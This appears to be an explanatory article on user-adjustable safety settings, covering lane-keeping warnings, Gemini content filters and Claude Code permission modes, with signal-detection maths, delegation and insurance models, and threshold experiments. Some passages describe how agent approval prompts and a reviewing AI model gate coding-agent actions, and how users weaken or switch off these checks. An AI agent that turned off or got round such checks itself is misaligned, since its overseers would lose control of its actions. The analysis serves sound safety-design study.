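# User-adjustable safety settings: when people can set their own protection, and who chooses less of it

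## What a user-adjustable safety setting is

A user-adjustable safety setting lets the person using a product change how readily it warns, asks, blocks or intervenes. Cars, search engines, hospital monitors and software tools commonly have one. The manufacturer builds the protection, and the user decides how much of it to keep, within any limits the manufacturer or the law sets.

A familiar example is the lane departure warning, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines as a system to warn drivers that their vehicle is drifting out of its lane. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires the warning to work at least between 65 and 130 km/h. On a straight, dry road, it must come before a tyre is more than 30 centimetres past the inner edge of the lane marking. Drivers can turn the warning off.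 Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist operation*, a page of the company's owner's manual, describes cars in which holding down a button on the steering wheel turns off both the warning and the automatic steering correction.

Content filters often offer several levels of strictness. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers using its Gemini AI models, describes a filter with four settings: off, block few, block some and block most. The system rates how likely a piece of text is to be unsafe, and the developer's setting determines which ratings are blocked. "Block few" stops only text with a high probability of being unsafe, while "block most" also stops text with a low probability. SafeSearch, the filter on Google's search engine, gives ordinary users a simpler control that can remove explicit results, blur explicit images or do nothing.

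The newest of these controls are in AI coding agents, programs built on a language model that edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains how users of its agent, Claude Code, set the permission mode, which determines which actions the agent may take without asking. In Manual mode, the user gets an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one action, before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Another mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

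### Four things a user may control

Depending on the setting, a user may control whether protection is on, how sensitive it is, what it covers, and how long a change lasts.

The on/off switch is the bluntest of these settings, and regulators have tried to make it less so. Under the European Commission's rules, a driver needs at least two deliberate actions to switch off the whole lane-keeping system, such as selecting a menu option and then confirming it. Muting the sound must be easy and must leave the rest of the system working, so a driver irritated by the noise can still keep the steering correction.

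Sensitivity depends on the threshold, the level of measured danger at which a system warns or blocks. The driver of a Mazda CX-5 can leave the lane warning on and choose whether it comes early, at a medium point or late. But the system may not measure what the user cares about. Google's filter measures the probability that text is unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, the filter might rate "The robot punched me" as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the second sentence more severe.

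Coverage means which dangers a protection deals with and what it may do about them. A developer using Gemini sets the filter separately for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters, so the maker of a violent video game can relax one category and leave the others strict. Some menus mix coverage with sensitivity. Honda's *Changing Settings* describes a system that keeps the car from leaving the road, with three positions besides off. On "Normal", the system starts steering the car back while it is still inside the lane edge. On "Wide", it starts when the car is outside the edge, and on "Warning Only" it shows a message but neither steers nor brakes. A count of drivers who had left "Normal" would therefore combine those who changed when the system acts with those who changed what it does.

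Safety settings differ in how long a change lasts. The Hyundai system keeps the last setting when the engine restarts, so one press of the button may last for years. European law requires the full lane-keeping function to come back on each time the driver starts the car. If the system is off in a car built to that rule, somebody switched it off on that trip. In a car that keeps the last setting, the driver may have switched it off long ago, or a previous owner may have done so.

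### False alarms and misses

Any system that warns or blocks can produce false alarms, where it acts though nothing is wrong, and misses, where it lets a real danger pass. A lax threshold lets more through, so it produces fewer false alarms but more misses than a strict one.

No threshold eliminates both missed dangers and false alarms, because safe and dangerous situations often produce the same readings. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In its stylised example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 10 or more as suspect will miss no one with the disease but alarm many healthy people. Raising the threshold to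 above 40 prevents false alarms but misses every patient with the disease whose pressure is 40 or lower. A threshold of 30 produces some errors of each kind.

Their illustration from breast cancer screening puts a price on moving the threshold. Suppose a radiologist orders further tests when the probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent, and this finds 80 of every 100 cancers while wrongly alarming 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent might find 95 of the cancers and wrongly alarm 50 of the healthy women. (Swets and colleagues call the lower threshold "lenient", because it takes less evidence to sound the alarm. In the vocabulary of safety settings it is the stricter of the two.)

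Lane warnings have the same problem. A drowsy driver drifting across a dashed line and an alert driver crossing it on purpose can produce much the same signal, and the European Commission acknowledged that current technology has particular difficulty telling them apart. It therefore required lane-keeping systems only to warn at dashed lines, not to steer the car back. It said that needless interventions might lead drivers to switch the system off. False alarms can therefore reduce safety as well as annoy drivers, because a driver who switches the system off also loses the true alarms.

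In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues distinguish a system's threshold from its ability to tell danger from its absence. That ability depends mostly on technology, and users can do little about it. They can easily move the threshold to adjust the balance between false alarms and missed dangers to the situation, but this doesn't make a poor detector more accurate at telling the two apart. A cook making a stir-fry may reasonably want a less sensitive smoke alarm for half an hour, and a children's intensive care unit needs different heart-rate limits for patients of different ages. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of such yes-or-no judgements, gives a formula for the best threshold based on how often the danger occurs and the value of each outcome.

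### Defaults and floors

The default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. For example, an adult who never opens the SafeSearch menu gets blurred explicit images. Companies also change their defaults. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asked by default before every file change and command, but auto mode has since become the standard starting mode in the terminal and in a widely used code editor. Google leaves the adjustable Gemini filters off by default in its recent models because it considers the models safe enough without them for most purposes. When a weak setting is the default, a user who has it may not have chosen it.

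A floor is a minimum level of protection that the user cannot go below. For example, Google always blocks content that endangers children, however a developer sets the adjustable filters. A floor can apply to only some users, as when a school locks SafeSearch at its strictest setting for its pupils. A protection that is hard to turn off is still a default, not a floor. Claude Code holds back a short list of actions even in its most permissive mode, but the user can turn off one of these safeguards, the prompt before dangerous deletions, with a setting that is hard to find.

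Lawmakers disagree about where floors belong. In the European Union, a driver may switch off automatic emergency braking through a sequence of actions. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* forbids manufacturers to provide a control that takes the braking below the required performance, with narrow exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. Drivers may still have some choice over the accompanying collision warning, but the car must pass the tests in whichever warning setting the testers choose. The standard applies to most new cars from September 2029. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator proposed moving that date to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

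### Why users may end up with too little protection

*Overconfidence* means rating one's skill too high or one's risk too low. A driver who drifts when tired, but believes that only other people do, sees little reason to keep the lane warning on.

*Productivity pressure* is the push to weaken protection because warnings and checks take time. A developer whose agent keeps stopping for approval cannot give it a large task and leave it unattended, and may turn off the approval prompts for that reason alone.

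*Habituation* is paying less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many actions in a row stop looking closely at them. Habituation makes settings harder to compare, because a strict setting may protect very little if the user no longer reads its warnings.

*Risk compensation* is behaving less carefully because one feels protected, as when a driver looks at a phone more often because the car will buzz at the edge of the lane. This can reduce the benefit of a strong setting. A driver who feels safe because the car has many other protections may also see no need for the lane warning.

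An *external cost* is harm from a user's setting that falls on someone else. If a driver switches off automatic braking for pedestrians, the driver avoids false alarms, but pedestrians bear most of the added danger. AI filters are similar in that the developer chooses the setting, but the application's users see whatever gets through.

*Self-selection* means that users choose their own settings, so people on weak settings differ from people on strong ones. Road-safety researchers call it selective recruitment. It is a problem for researchers more than for users. If careful drivers keep the lane warning on and fast drivers turn it off, the drivers with the warning will crash less even if the warning does nothing.

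### Three readings of a weak setting

The central question is when people get better results by choosing their own level of protection than they would under a fixed setting. Botzer and colleagues write that users may fit a system to their needs and circumstances, or they may choose badly and do worse than if they had left it alone.

The main argument for letting users choose is that they know things manufacturers do not. Legislators in the European Union accepted this argument for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a system that warns the driver at the speed limit or holds the car to it. They wanted drivers to be able to switch it off when bad weather, conflicting markings at roadworks or missing signs cause false warnings. They also recognised that a driver might need to override emergency braking or lane-keeping where the system would add to the danger. The argument against choice is that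 the pressures described above can lead users to lower a setting when the danger has not changed.

An observer often cannot tell which case applies. Suppose three cars pass with their lane warnings off. The first driver is in a construction zone where old and new markings cross, knows the warning is useless there, and will turn it back on afterwards. This driver understands the situation and needs no correction. The second driver got irritated and gave up on the system after months of beeping at deliberate lane changes, and needs a better warning. The third often drives tired and is sure of noticing any drift in time. This driver misjudges the risk, and information or a floor might help. All three cars would be counted as "off" in a survey of settings, but a policy designed for one of these drivers may harm another. For example, a floor that protects the tired driver forces false warnings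 on the driver in the construction zone.

The readings can also overlap. Irritation with a warning can be partly justified, because a warning that is usually wrong is less useful. And a well-informed choice can still put other people at risk. A developer may correctly judge that an unsupervised agent saves more time than it puts at risk, but still be risking a customer's files.

Different kinds of evidence help to separate these readings, but none does so completely. Theory can show which setting would suit a user who faces given risks and drawbacks, and therefore which choices are mistakes, but not how many people make them. In a controlled experiment, the researcher fixes the danger and the payoffs, so a poor choice leads to a worse score. However, participants usually risk losing a little money rather than being injured. In field trials, researchers can record when people switch the system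 off and how fast they drive in ordinary conditions, but volunteers may not be typical drivers.

Observing products in use covers far more people and shows what they do. It rarely shows why they do it, and self-selection affects every comparison between users on different settings. Surveys and interviews supply reasons, but people who misjudge a risk will not give misjudgement as their reason.

Accident investigators can sometimes establish exactly which protections were on. European law requires new cars to carry an event data recorder, which the driver cannot deactivate and which stores the state of the car's safety systems around the moment of a collision. The same law forbids the recorder to store anything that would identify the car or its owner. A researcher working from these records can learn that the lane-keeping system was off when a car crashed, but cannot identify the driver to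 ask why. The records also leave out trips on which someone switched the system off and arrived safely.

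## When a user's own setting should be the best one: the theory

In signal detection theory, one threshold minimizes the average harm from errors, given how often danger occurs and how harmful each type of error is. If a user sets a different threshold, the user or someone else bears the extra harm.

### The rule for the best threshold

A system should warn or block when

L > ((1 − P) / P) × (F / M)

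L is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the system's current reading occurs in dangerous situations divided by how often it occurs in safe ones. If a reading is ten times as common when a driver is drifting as when the driver is steering normally, L is 10. P is the probability of danger before the system takes any reading, so (1 − P) / P is the odds against danger. F is how bad a false alarm is, and M is how bad a miss is.

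Botzer and colleagues give a more general form, in which each of the four possible outcomes has its own value. F is then how much worse a false alarm is than correctly giving no warning, and M is how much worse a miss is than a correct warning. If a correct warning prevents only half the damage, M equals only that half.

The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from silence and from a warning. If q is the probability of danger after the reading, the expected loss is qM from silence and (1 − q)F from a warning, so warning is better when q / (1 − q) is greater than F / M. By Bayes' theorem, q / (1 − q) equals the odds of danger before the reading, P / (1 − P), multiplied by L. Substituting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule.

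This rule is equivalent to warning when the probability q exceeds F / (F + M). A threshold therefore implies how bad the person setting it considers a miss relative to a false alarm. A radiologist who orders further tests at a 5 per cent probability of cancer treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless test, or 49 times as bad if the threshold is 2 per cent.

### One detector, five cases

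Suppose a safety system scores each action an AI agent is about to take and stops those that score above a threshold. The scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe actions and on 2 for dangerous ones. One action in 100 is dangerous. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 100, for example one minute spent on a needless approval prompt and 100 minutes spent repairing damage.

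The right-hand side of the rule is 99 × 1/100, or 0.99. With these curves, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(2x − 2), which reaches 0.99 at a score of about 1.0. At that threshold the system stops 84 per cent of dangerous actions and 16 per cent of safe ones. The average cost per action is 0.32, about half from misses and half from false alarms. The cost would be 1.00 with the system off and 0.99 if it stopped every action.

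| User | Threshold | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk correctly and bears all the costs | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 0.32 |
| Thinks one action in 500 is dangerous | 1.8 | 58% | 3.6% | 0.46 |
| Bears only a fifth of the cost of a miss | 1.8 | 58% | 3.6% | 0.12 to the user, 0.46 in all |
| Works in a disposable test environment, strict setting | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 0.17 |
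| Works in a disposable test environment, own best setting | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.04 |

The user who thinks one action in 500 is dangerous applies the rule correctly but to a wrong estimate. The threshold rises to 1.8, and false alarms fall by more than three quarters, which the user will notice and like. But the system now misses 42 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 16 per cent, and the total cost rises by almost half.

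Another user knows the true risk but bears only a fifth of the damage, perhaps because most of the files at risk belong to a customer. For this user a miss costs 20, so the rule again gives a threshold of about 1.8. Moving to that threshold lowers the user's own cost from 0.19 to 0.12 per action but raises the cost to everyone else from 0.13 to 0.34.

These two users have chosen the same setting but need different remedies. Telling the misinformed user the true risk would bring the threshold back to 1.0. The user with the customer's files already knows the risk, so information would not change that user's setting. Making that user liable for the customer's losses would, or the user could be required to keep a minimum level of protection. Liability would not help the misinformed user, who already bears the whole loss and misjudges how often it will happen.

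The argument for choice is strongest in the disposable test environment. If an agent can damage only a copy that the user will delete anyway, a miss might mean a loss of 5. The strict setting then produces a loss of 0.17 per action, nearly all of it from false alarms, compared with 0.04 for the user's own best setting and 0.05 with the system switched off. A manufacturer that fixed the threshold at 1.0 for everybody would make this user's losses four times as large as necessary, but fixing it at 2.5 would be much worse for users with valuable files.

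People can also go wrong by using only part of the rule. Botzer and colleagues list several simpler rules from earlier research. One maximises the number of correct decisions and ignores the cost of each error. In the example, it gives a threshold of 3.3, at which the system misses 90 per cent of dangerous actions. Another includes the costs but assumes that danger and safety are equally likely. It gives a threshold of −1.3, at which the system stops 90 per cent of safe actions. Both thresholds result in a cost of about 0.90 per action, little better than having no system.

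A better detector reduces the loss from all of these mistakes. If the two curves were three standard deviations apart instead of two, the lowest possible loss would fall from 0.32 to 0.13. A user who underestimated the danger fivefold would have a loss of 0.19, which is still less than a perfectly informed user has with the weaker detector. Who controls the threshold therefore matters most when the detector is poor.

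### When a person has to respond to the warning

These costs are based on the assumption that the system blocks dangerous actions itself or that the user heeds every warning. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) point out that the best threshold for an alarm on its own may not be best for a person using it. A very sensitive smoke alarm, for example, may leave people less safe if they learn to ignore it.

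Habituation can reverse the ranking of settings in the worked example too. The strict threshold flags 84 per cent of dangerous actions and the lax one flags 58 per cent. If users heed every warning on the lax setting but fewer than about 69 per cent on the strict one, the lax setting prevents more harm. The formula has no term for habituation, so a designer would have to measure how people respond at each threshold.

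The best threshold may also depend on the user's skill, but theory alone does not settle whether novices or experts need the more sensitive setting. Gadala and colleagues consider a collision warning for drivers. Novices often overlook danger, so they may need the more sensitive setting, while its false alarms would only tire experts. But novices may also brake hard at a false alarm that an expert would ignore, in which case they need the less sensitive setting. Evidence supports both effects, and rain could reverse the answer by making it harder for experts to see and more dangerous for novices to brake. Gadala and colleagues conclude that designers have to test each tool on representative users. A haulage company might then use the results to set the threshold for each driver.

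That conclusion weakens the case for fixed settings, but it doesn't favour leaving the choice to users. Some adjustable tools come with no guidance on how to adjust them. Gadala and colleagues mention a breast cancer detection system that offers nine combinations of settings. They also note that an adjustable threshold lets an organisation pass responsibility for some failures to its users.

Some designers decide how many false alarms the user can tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches the most danger within that budget. This method, known as the Neyman–Pearson approach, avoids having to assign a cost to a miss. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) applies it to a system that listens for road hazards the cameras cannot see. Even small budgets of 1, 2 and 5 per cent produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, though these rates are rough because the recordings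 contained only about six minutes of such driving. In the worked example, a 5 per cent budget gives a threshold of about 1.6 and a cost of 0.41, which is worse than the optimum because the budget is set without considering the cost of a miss.

### Why users may not find their best setting

In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analyse when users can set a threshold correctly and identify two obstacles. The right setting is hard to work out, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and the information needed to work it out is hard to collect.

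In the worked example, even the best threshold produces many false alarms. Over 10,000 actions, the system stops 84 dangerous actions, misses 16 and raises about 1,580 false alarms. False alarms outnumber misses by about 100 to 1, but each miss does 100 times as much harm, so the two kinds of error do about the same harm in total. Moving the threshold either way would increase the overall harm. A user could still reasonably think the system is badly adjusted, because only one warning in 20 is correct.

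When a danger is rare, often only a small proportion of a detector's warnings are correct, even if the detector is very sensitive and warns only on strong evidence (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995). At the lax threshold of 1.8, six warnings in seven would still be false. A user who keeps raising the threshold until most warnings are correct will have very little protection.

False alarms take time to deal with, which is sometimes a good reason to want fewer of them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people tested a tool that marks brief arousals in sleep recordings. Four wanted a higher threshold and said that false detections slowed them down. One preferred adding a few missed arousals by hand to deleting many false ones. That preference fits the formula if adding a missed arousal is quick. Six of the eight nevertheless opposed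 giving users a slider to adjust the threshold.

Users learn about false alarms much faster than they learn about misses. They can tell within a day how disruptive false alarms are, but may take months to learn how often danger occurs. If one action in 100 is dangerous, a user has a 13 per cent chance of meeting no dangerous action in the first 200. If users then move from the strict threshold to the lax one, false alarms over the next 200 actions drop from 32 to 7 on average. For 43 per cent of these users, the system will miss nothing in that time, so they will see a large benefit and no drawback.

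A manufacturer can test more easily than a user can how often its detector stops dangerous actions and how often it stops safe ones. These rates stay the same unless the detector or the kinds of action change. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common danger is where the product is used. With data from many customers, the manufacturer can estimate the danger for a typical user, but it usually cannot tell whether a particular user's files are backed up or irreplaceable. The user knows what is at stake, but neither of them has all the information the formula requires.

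Meyer and Sheridan conclude that users often cannot identify the best setting and so are unlikely to choose an adequate one. Their analysis explains why people might choose badly, but measuring how far off they are takes experiments. For example, *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk* (Qin, 2024) reports that people in severe-weather experiments often decline protection that would be worth its cost.

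### Free choice, a floor or a fixed setting

Economists have studied a similar problem called delegation, in which a person in charge lets someone better informed make a decision but limits their options because they want something different. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) traces much of this work to Bengt Holmström, whose 1977 and 1984 papers led many others to study well-informed but biased managers.

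The following example uses the early models' simplifying assumptions. Protection levels run from 0 (off) to 10. The right level depends on the user's situation and is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The user knows the right level, but the manufacturer does not. However, the user always chooses a level 2 points too low, or 0 if the right level is below 2, because of overconfidence or because others bear some of the harm. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one.

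The best fixed setting is 5, which gives an average loss of 8.3. Free choice gives 3.5, so here users' knowledge reduces the loss by much more than their bias increases it. Free choice above a floor of 2 gives 2.9, and no other floor does better. The advantage of free choice shrinks as the bias grows, and a fixed setting is better once users choose more than about 3.3 points too low. If they choose 5 points too low, the best floor is 5 and every user ends up on it, which is the same as a fixed setting of 5.

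Even the best floor makes some users worse off. In the example with a bias of 2 points, the floor helps users whose right level is between 1 and 4, who would otherwise have chosen too low a setting. It hurts those whose right level is below 1, such as the developer with the disposable test environment.

Amador and colleagues work out the best restriction for a person deciding how much to save. The person has a reason to spend more or less now that no one else can observe, and is also tempted to spend too much, but can commit in advance to a smaller set of options. Amador and colleagues prove that the best set always imposes a minimum level of saving, and that this minimum rises as the temptation gets stronger. The people who want to spend the most want more than any genuine need could justify. Letting them choose different amounts does not help, so the best rule holds them all to the same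 minimum.

A minimum alone is the best rule only if needs are distributed in a certain way. The quantity (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) must increase with θ throughout the range in which people choose freely. Here θ is the strength of the need to spend, f(θ) is its density, F(θ) is the share of people whose need is no greater than θ, and β is a number up to 1 that falls as temptation grows. Roughly, the number of people must not drop too sharply as the need gets stronger. Where it does, the person can do better by also ruling out some options in the middle. People who would have chosen those options must then save either more or less, and the change helps if enough of them save more.

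For a safety setting, protection replaces saving in the model, and the floor replaces the minimum saving requirement. The mathematics is the same whatever causes the bias. Amador and colleagues apply the same model to a parent who wants a child to study more than the child would choose to, and to people who ignore the benefit of their choices to others. A floor can therefore counter both misjudgement and external costs, which is useful when nobody can tell which of them led to a weak setting.

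But their model compares restrictions only with other restrictions. It leaves out payments and charges, so it does not show that a floor is better than making users pay for the damage they cause. Amador and colleagues note that governments use financial incentives as well as quantity limits against pollution. The model also leaves out better information. If telling users the true risk removed their bias, it would also remove the reason for the floor.

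The result that a minimum is always worthwhile also requires a limit on how strong a genuine need can be, because without one, complete freedom can be best. It further requires that outsiders can't verify the user's private reason. If they could, the rule could depend on that reason directly. For example, a coding agent that could confirm it was running on an isolated machine could allow the laxest setting only there. This would exempt the developer with a disposable environment from the minimum without lowering it for anyone else.

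It may also be better to penalize exceptions than to forbid them. *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2012) shows that in some versions of the savings problem, the best contract lets people withdraw more if they pay a penalty, even though nobody gains from the penalty. People with a strong need pay it and others don't. European rules impose a similar small penalty by requiring drivers to take two deliberate actions before they can switch off lane-keeping. This only works if the people with the best reasons are also the most willing to accept the penalty, and an overconfident driver in a hurry may be just as willing.

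All of these models assume that users know their own situation. If Meyer and Sheridan are right about how hard it is to learn the danger, users have less private knowledge than the models assume, and free choice is less beneficial. The savings model also assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, but a floor does not help users who protect themselves too much.

### When compulsory protection hurts careful people

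Sandroni and Squintani (2007), in *Overconfidence, Insurance and Paternalism*, show that compulsory insurance can make careful people worse off. A common argument for compulsory protection assumes otherwise: that it helps people who underestimate their risk without harming careful people, who would have chosen it anyway.

The argument starts from a standard 1976 model by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in which competing insurers cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. Insurers offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. They keep the cheap cover small so that high-risk people will not want it, which leaves low-risk people with less insurance than they would like. A compulsory basic policy can help everybody if there are enough low-risk people. High-risk people get some cover at a better price and have less reason to buy the cheap policy, so insurers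 can offer low-risk people more cover.

Sandroni and Squintani add overconfident people, who are high-risk but believe they are low-risk. These people buy the cheap policy, so insurers have to raise its price to cover their accidents. If the accident risks are 4 and 1 per cent and equal numbers of overconfident and low-risk people buy the policy, the price per 100 of cover rises from 1 to 2.5. Once there are enough overconfident customers, people who know they are high-risk no longer want the cheap policy, so insurers don't have to limit its cover. Compulsory cover then makes low-risk people worse off instead of better off, because they pay towards other people's accidents.

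Sandroni and Squintani find that a voluntary course that teaches drivers to judge their own risk can do better, if it is cheap and effective. As fewer overconfident drivers buy the cheap policy, its price falls, which helps low-risk drivers. Drivers who learn their true risk buy more suitable cover, and those who already knew they were high-risk are unaffected.

Only part of this applies to safety settings. A minimum setting for lane warnings does not pool drivers at a common price, so the burden on careful drivers is false alarms rather than premiums. Sandroni and Squintani also exclude liability insurance, which covers harm to others, so their result does not count against a minimum that protects pedestrians or customers.

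Overconfidence may also not be the main reason people buy too little insurance. Coats and Bajtelsmit's *Optimism, overconfidence, and insurance decisions* reports an experiment that separated optimism about events from confidence in one's own ability. Optimists were more likely to underinsure, while overconfidence had no significant effect. If the same is true of safety settings, a course on judging one's own skill would address the wrong belief.

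### When cautious people choose more protection

In the standard insurance model, the people most at risk buy the most cover. In *Propitious Selection in Insurance*, Hemenway (1992) proposes the opposite pattern, propitious selection, in which cautious people both avoid danger and buy insurance, while people who like risk tend to do neither. In his survey evidence, people with liability cover for their cars were less likely than others to drink and drive, and more likely to look after their health.

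For safety settings, this means that the people who most need protection are the most likely to turn it off. Suppose that, without protection, 4 per cent of 1,000 risky drivers and 1 per cent of 1,000 careful drivers would crash in a year. Protection halves the risk for anyone who uses it, but only 30 per cent of the risky drivers use it, compared with 80 per cent of the careful ones.

| | Drivers | Crashes |
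|---|---|---|
| Risky, protected | 300 | 6 |
| Risky, unprotected | 700 | 28 |
| Careful, protected | 800 | 4 |
| Careful, unprotected | 200 | 2 |

Without any protection there would be 50 crashes. When drivers choose for themselves there are 40, a fall of 20 per cent. If the same number of drivers used the protection but were picked at random, the fall would be 27.5 per cent. If everyone used it, the fall would be 50 per cent.

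A researcher who compared users with non-users would overestimate the benefit here. The 1,100 protected drivers have 10 crashes (0.9 per cent) and the 900 unprotected drivers have 30 (3.3 per cent), so protection seems to cut the risk by 73 per cent, although it really cuts it by half. Even if protection did nothing, protected drivers would crash 45 per cent less often, because a larger share of them are careful. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans found this kind of sorting among people who wear seat belts.

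The bias also distorts predictions about a floor. Applying the 73 per cent to the remaining 900 drivers gives a prediction of 18 crashes under universal use. Extrapolating from the overall fall, 20 per cent with 55 per cent of drivers protected, gives 32. The correct figure is 25. Comparing users with non-users overstates how well the protection works, and extrapolating the overall trend understates what a floor would achieve, because the drivers who have not yet adopted the protection are mostly the risky ones. The 1,100 voluntary users prevented 10 crashes, and protecting the other 900 would prevent 15 more.

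Hemenway's argument depends on the same trait making people both careful and keen on protection. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry suggest in *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets* that the link between wanting insurance and expecting to claim differs between markets, so this condition holds in some and not in others. *Sources of Advantageous Selection* notes that anything else people know about themselves can produce the same pattern as caution if it goes with more cover and less risk. For safety settings, technical knowledge is one candidate, since a user who understands the menu may also make fewer dangerous mistakes.

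Technical knowledge can also have the opposite effect, if experts switch off a protection because they have backups and can recover from errors, while beginners in danger keep it on. Suppose that 80 per cent of the risky drivers and 30 per cent of the careful ones use the protection. Crashes now fall by 35 per cent, more than if the same number of drivers were chosen at random to use it. But protected drivers crash only about 5 per cent less often than unprotected ones, so a protection that halves the risk looks almost useless. A researcher who does not know whether risky or careful people are more likely to use a protection cannot tell whether this comparison overstates or understates its effect. Assigning the protection at random removes the problem, because the two groups then contain the same mixture of risky and careful drivers.

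## Controlled experiments on thresholds and permission rules

In one of the first experiments on adjustable warnings, Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) let some people set a system's threshold themselves and gave others a system that moved to the best threshold automatically. According to Botzer and colleagues' summary, the people who set their own thresholds did almost as well as the others but moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

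Both findings can be true because people can often miss the best setting but lose little if they stay close to it. In the earlier example of an AI agent, moving the threshold from its best value of 1.0 to 1.3 raises the cost per action only from 0.32 to 0.34, while moving it to 1.8 raises the cost to 0.46.

### How far people miss the best alarm setting

Botzer and colleagues measured the distance in two experiments. In the first, 72 engineering students ran a simulated production line. For each product, a light turned red if a measurement exceeded the threshold and green otherwise. The student then used only this light to decide whether to make the product. Either 15 or 85 per cent of products were faulty. In some batches a missed fault lost the student 120 points and a false alarm 50, and in others these penalties were reversed. Students could see all these figures. They set the threshold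 before each batch of 40 products, could change it after every ten, and earned up to about $7 depending on their score.

One group had only these figures. A second group could also see, for any threshold they considered, how often the light would turn red for faulty products and how often for intact ones. A third group saw how often a red or green light would be right.

The table shows how strong the evidence of a fault had to be before the light turned red, measured by the likelihood ratio L from the formula for the best threshold. A higher L means a laxer setting.

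| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best setting | Group shown how often the light turns red | Group shown how often the light is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 15% | False alarm | 13.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 85% | Miss | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 85% | False alarm | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

The students who saw how often the light would turn red set their thresholds too close to the middle, so they were too strict when faults were rare and too lax when faults were common. The students who saw how often the light would be right adjusted much better to the number of faults but almost ignored the penalties for errors. Their thresholds barely changed when a miss went from carrying the smaller penalty to carrying the larger one.

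Many safety settings deal with dangers that are uncommon but serious if missed, as in the first row. In that case, the students who knew how often the light would be right set their protection too low, although they had the best scores overall. They demanded more than twice as much evidence as they should have.

Students in all three groups moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When the costs were reversed, students should have changed the amount of evidence they required almost sixfold, but they changed it by a factor of about 1.6. Between rare and common faults, the amount should have differed 32-fold, but it differed sevenfold. Students did not learn to give the costs more weight with practice.

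Based on the detection rates that Botzer and colleagues report, a student who always obeyed the light would lose about 5 points per product with the best setting for each batch. The student would lose about 6 with the average settings of the best-informed group, about 7 with those of the group shown how often the light turns red, and about 9 with a threshold fixed at the midpoint for every batch. On average, then, even small adjustments were better than a fixed threshold.

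Individual students did worse than these averages suggest. The best-informed group actually lost 8.7 points per product, the group shown how often the light turns red lost 9.9, and the group with no extra information lost 11.8. Students' thresholds varied widely around the average, and students overruled the light on 5 to 10 per cent of products, although they had no other information about those products. They would probably have overruled a light with a fixed threshold too, so the actual scores do not show whether fixing the threshold would have helped the least informed group.

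When asked how they had chosen, many students in the second experiment told Botzer and colleagues that they had looked for a threshold that gave them about 95 per cent confidence in one kind of result and about 85 per cent in the other. This rule of thumb ignores the costs, and it works badly when danger is rare and even a well-set alarm is usually wrong. In the earlier example, a user who insisted that 80 per cent of warnings be correct would get a system that stops only about 5 per cent of dangerous actions. Botzer and colleagues expect this kind of error for rare faults but did not test it. They recommend showing people how often an alarm would be right only when the danger is not very rare.

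The second experiment, with 57 students, tested the two reasons for changing a threshold separately. At first, 30 per cent of products were faulty and false alarms cost more than misses. Botzer and colleagues then changed either the share of faulty products or the costs, choosing the numbers so that the best new threshold was L = 0.42 in both cases. When faults became more common, students who saw how often the light would be right moved the threshold to 0.20, which was stricter than necessary. When a miss instead came to cost more than five times as much as a false alarm, they moved it only to 1.5, which was far too lax.

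Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers set a threshold automatically wherever they can calculate the best one. Otherwise, people can be trusted to move the threshold in the right direction when circumstances change, but their settings may still be far from the best.

### Whether the choice itself helps

These experiments compare the settings people choose with an ideal setting. But a manufacturer deciding whether to make a setting adjustable needs to know how people who can adjust it do compared with people who can't.

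Botzer and colleagues describe a study of forecasting software by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) that compared people who could choose the forecasting model with people who were given one. Those who could choose were more satisfied, but their forecasts were no better on average because some of them picked inferior models. Those who picked accurate models did significantly better than people who were given the same models, so choosing a good model seems to have helped people use it well.

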